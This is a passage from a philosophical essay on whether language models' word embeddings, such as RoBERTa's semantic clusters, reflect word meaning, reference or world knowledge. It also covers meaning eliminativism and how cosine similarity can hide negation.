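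Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that language models' words refer. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. In their example, Luke, a human speaker, has this intention and ants do not, but they leave open whether language models have it. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

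Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach a similar conclusion without counting models as members of the community. They argue that even n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences and need no embeddings, produce meaningful text. If they are right, a system can produce meaningful text without semantic clusters.

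### The politicians' names

Grindrod and Grindrod found a cluster of politicians' names in RoBERTa, including "Obama" and "Tillerson". The cluster may reflect facts about the world rather than what the names mean, depending on which theory of meaning is correct.

According to direct referentialists, a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the person it refers to. On this view, a cluster of names reflects knowledge of the world rather than meaning. For example, Rex Tillerson ran an oil company before he became US secretary of state. If he had stayed in business, his name would probably have been grouped with different words, although nothing about English would have changed. Conceptual role theory suggests instead that clusters can reflect meaning. If a concept's relations to other concepts make up its meaning, the link between "Obama" and "president" can be part of what people mean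 by the name.

The same disagreement arises over ordinary words. Piantadosi and Hill say the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water and even led people to revise what the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen think the meaning obviously did not change, because scientists had simply learned something about water. Embeddings trained on texts from before and after the discovery would probably show "water" moving closer to "hydrogen", but both sides could accept that result and still disagree about whether the word's meaning had changed.

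A useful question is whether someone could use a word competently without having the information its cluster reflects. Someone who has never heard that Obama held office can still use his name to ask who he is, but someone who does not realise that "fantastic" expresses praise has not learned the word. RoBERTa's group of first names, such as "Michael" and "Emily", falls somewhere in between, since being a first name is partly a fact about how English speakers use the word. Evidence about word meaning in particular should therefore come from groups like the words of praise or the words for smells, with groups of politicians and sports teams counted separately.

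### Whether words have stored meanings

The clusters in static embeddings provide better evidence on a narrower question, whether a system needs to store a meaning for each word. Meaning eliminativism is the view that it does not, and that people can work out what a word contributes on a particular occasion without first looking up a fixed meaning. François Recanati named the view, and Jeffrey Elman and Agustín Rayo have arguably defended versions of it.

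A transformer's static embeddings might only identify each word and perhaps its grammar, leaving the later layers to supply all the semantic information from context. Grindrod and Grindrod mention one reason to expect this, which is that RoBERTa-base has just 768 numbers for each word's static embedding but tens of millions in its layers. However, the whole table of static embeddings contains about 38.6 million numbers (50,265 × 768), nearly a third of the model, so it has plenty of room for semantic information.

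The groups for smells, body parts and unpleasant words are strong evidence against this kind of eliminativism in RoBERTa, because there would be no reason for mere placeholders to be arranged by meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models rely on a store of word meanings.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because finding information in the table does not show that the layers use it. RoBERTa also uses the table at the output, to score which word best fills a gap. Words that fit similar gaps need similar vectors to get similar scores, so this use alone could produce semantic groups. To test whether the layers use the information when reading, researchers could replace the input vector for "knee" with the vector for "neck", and then with the vector for an unrelated noun of similar frequency. If "neck" worsens the predictions for the surrounding words much less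 than the unrelated noun does, the network is probably using what the vectors for "knee" and "neck" have in common.

Elman's followers have another reply, based on his view that, as Piantadosi and Hill describe it, a word's meaning is its effect on other mental states. If so, words with similar effects could have similar vectors without those vectors being meanings. The clusters show that the vectors are not blank placeholders, but the vectors could still be stored cues that produce meaning only in context.

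The result also provides little direct evidence about people. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes that language models interpret sentences, and suggests that sceptics can instead treat them as scientific models of a system that does. Clusters in RoBERTa would then show one way that fixed word information and context could combine. Finding out whether human minds work this way would require separate evidence.

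### The embedding and the system

According to Grindrod, a transformer's interpretation of a sentence is found in the contextual embeddings of its words. Tests of static embeddings examine only what the model starts from, and tests of sentence embeddings usually examine a single pooled vector, so neither kind of test covers everything the model does with a text.

Suppose a model represents "The court upheld the ban" as (10, 1) and its negation as (10, −1). The cosine between them is 0.98, so clustering would almost certainly put them together. A later part of the network could still multiply the second number by 5 and convert the result into a probability that the ban survived:

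P = 1 / (1 + e^(−5x))

Here x is the second number in the vector. The probability is 0.993 for the original sentence and 0.007 for the negation, so the network separates the two using a difference that hardly affects the cosine. A model that generates text also has more information than one pooled vector provides, because its layers can use the separate vector for "not".

Many embedding models give a sentence and its negation high similarity, but this is weak evidence about what a chat model understands. A better test is to give the chat model the sentence and ask a question whose answer depends on the negation, such as whether a ban remained in place. The similarity matters much more in a search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity alone, because no later layer can recover the distinction. Such a search engine can rank a document that contradicts the query almost as high as one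 that agrees with it.

Zimmerman and colleagues argue that language models prove that patterns of use are sufficient for reasonably human-like language performance, since the models receive only sequences of symbols. The performance of a whole model is stronger evidence for the distributional view than clusters can be, but it does not show that vectors taken from the model are arranged by meaning, or that k-means would find the distinctions the model makes.

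The argument also needs qualification because many current models learn from images as well as text. Even for text, Lenci (2023) points out in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* that ChatGPT owed much of its performance to people who labelled and corrected the model's output. Their judgements gave it information that was not in the original texts, so its abilities do not show what a model can learn from patterns of use alone.
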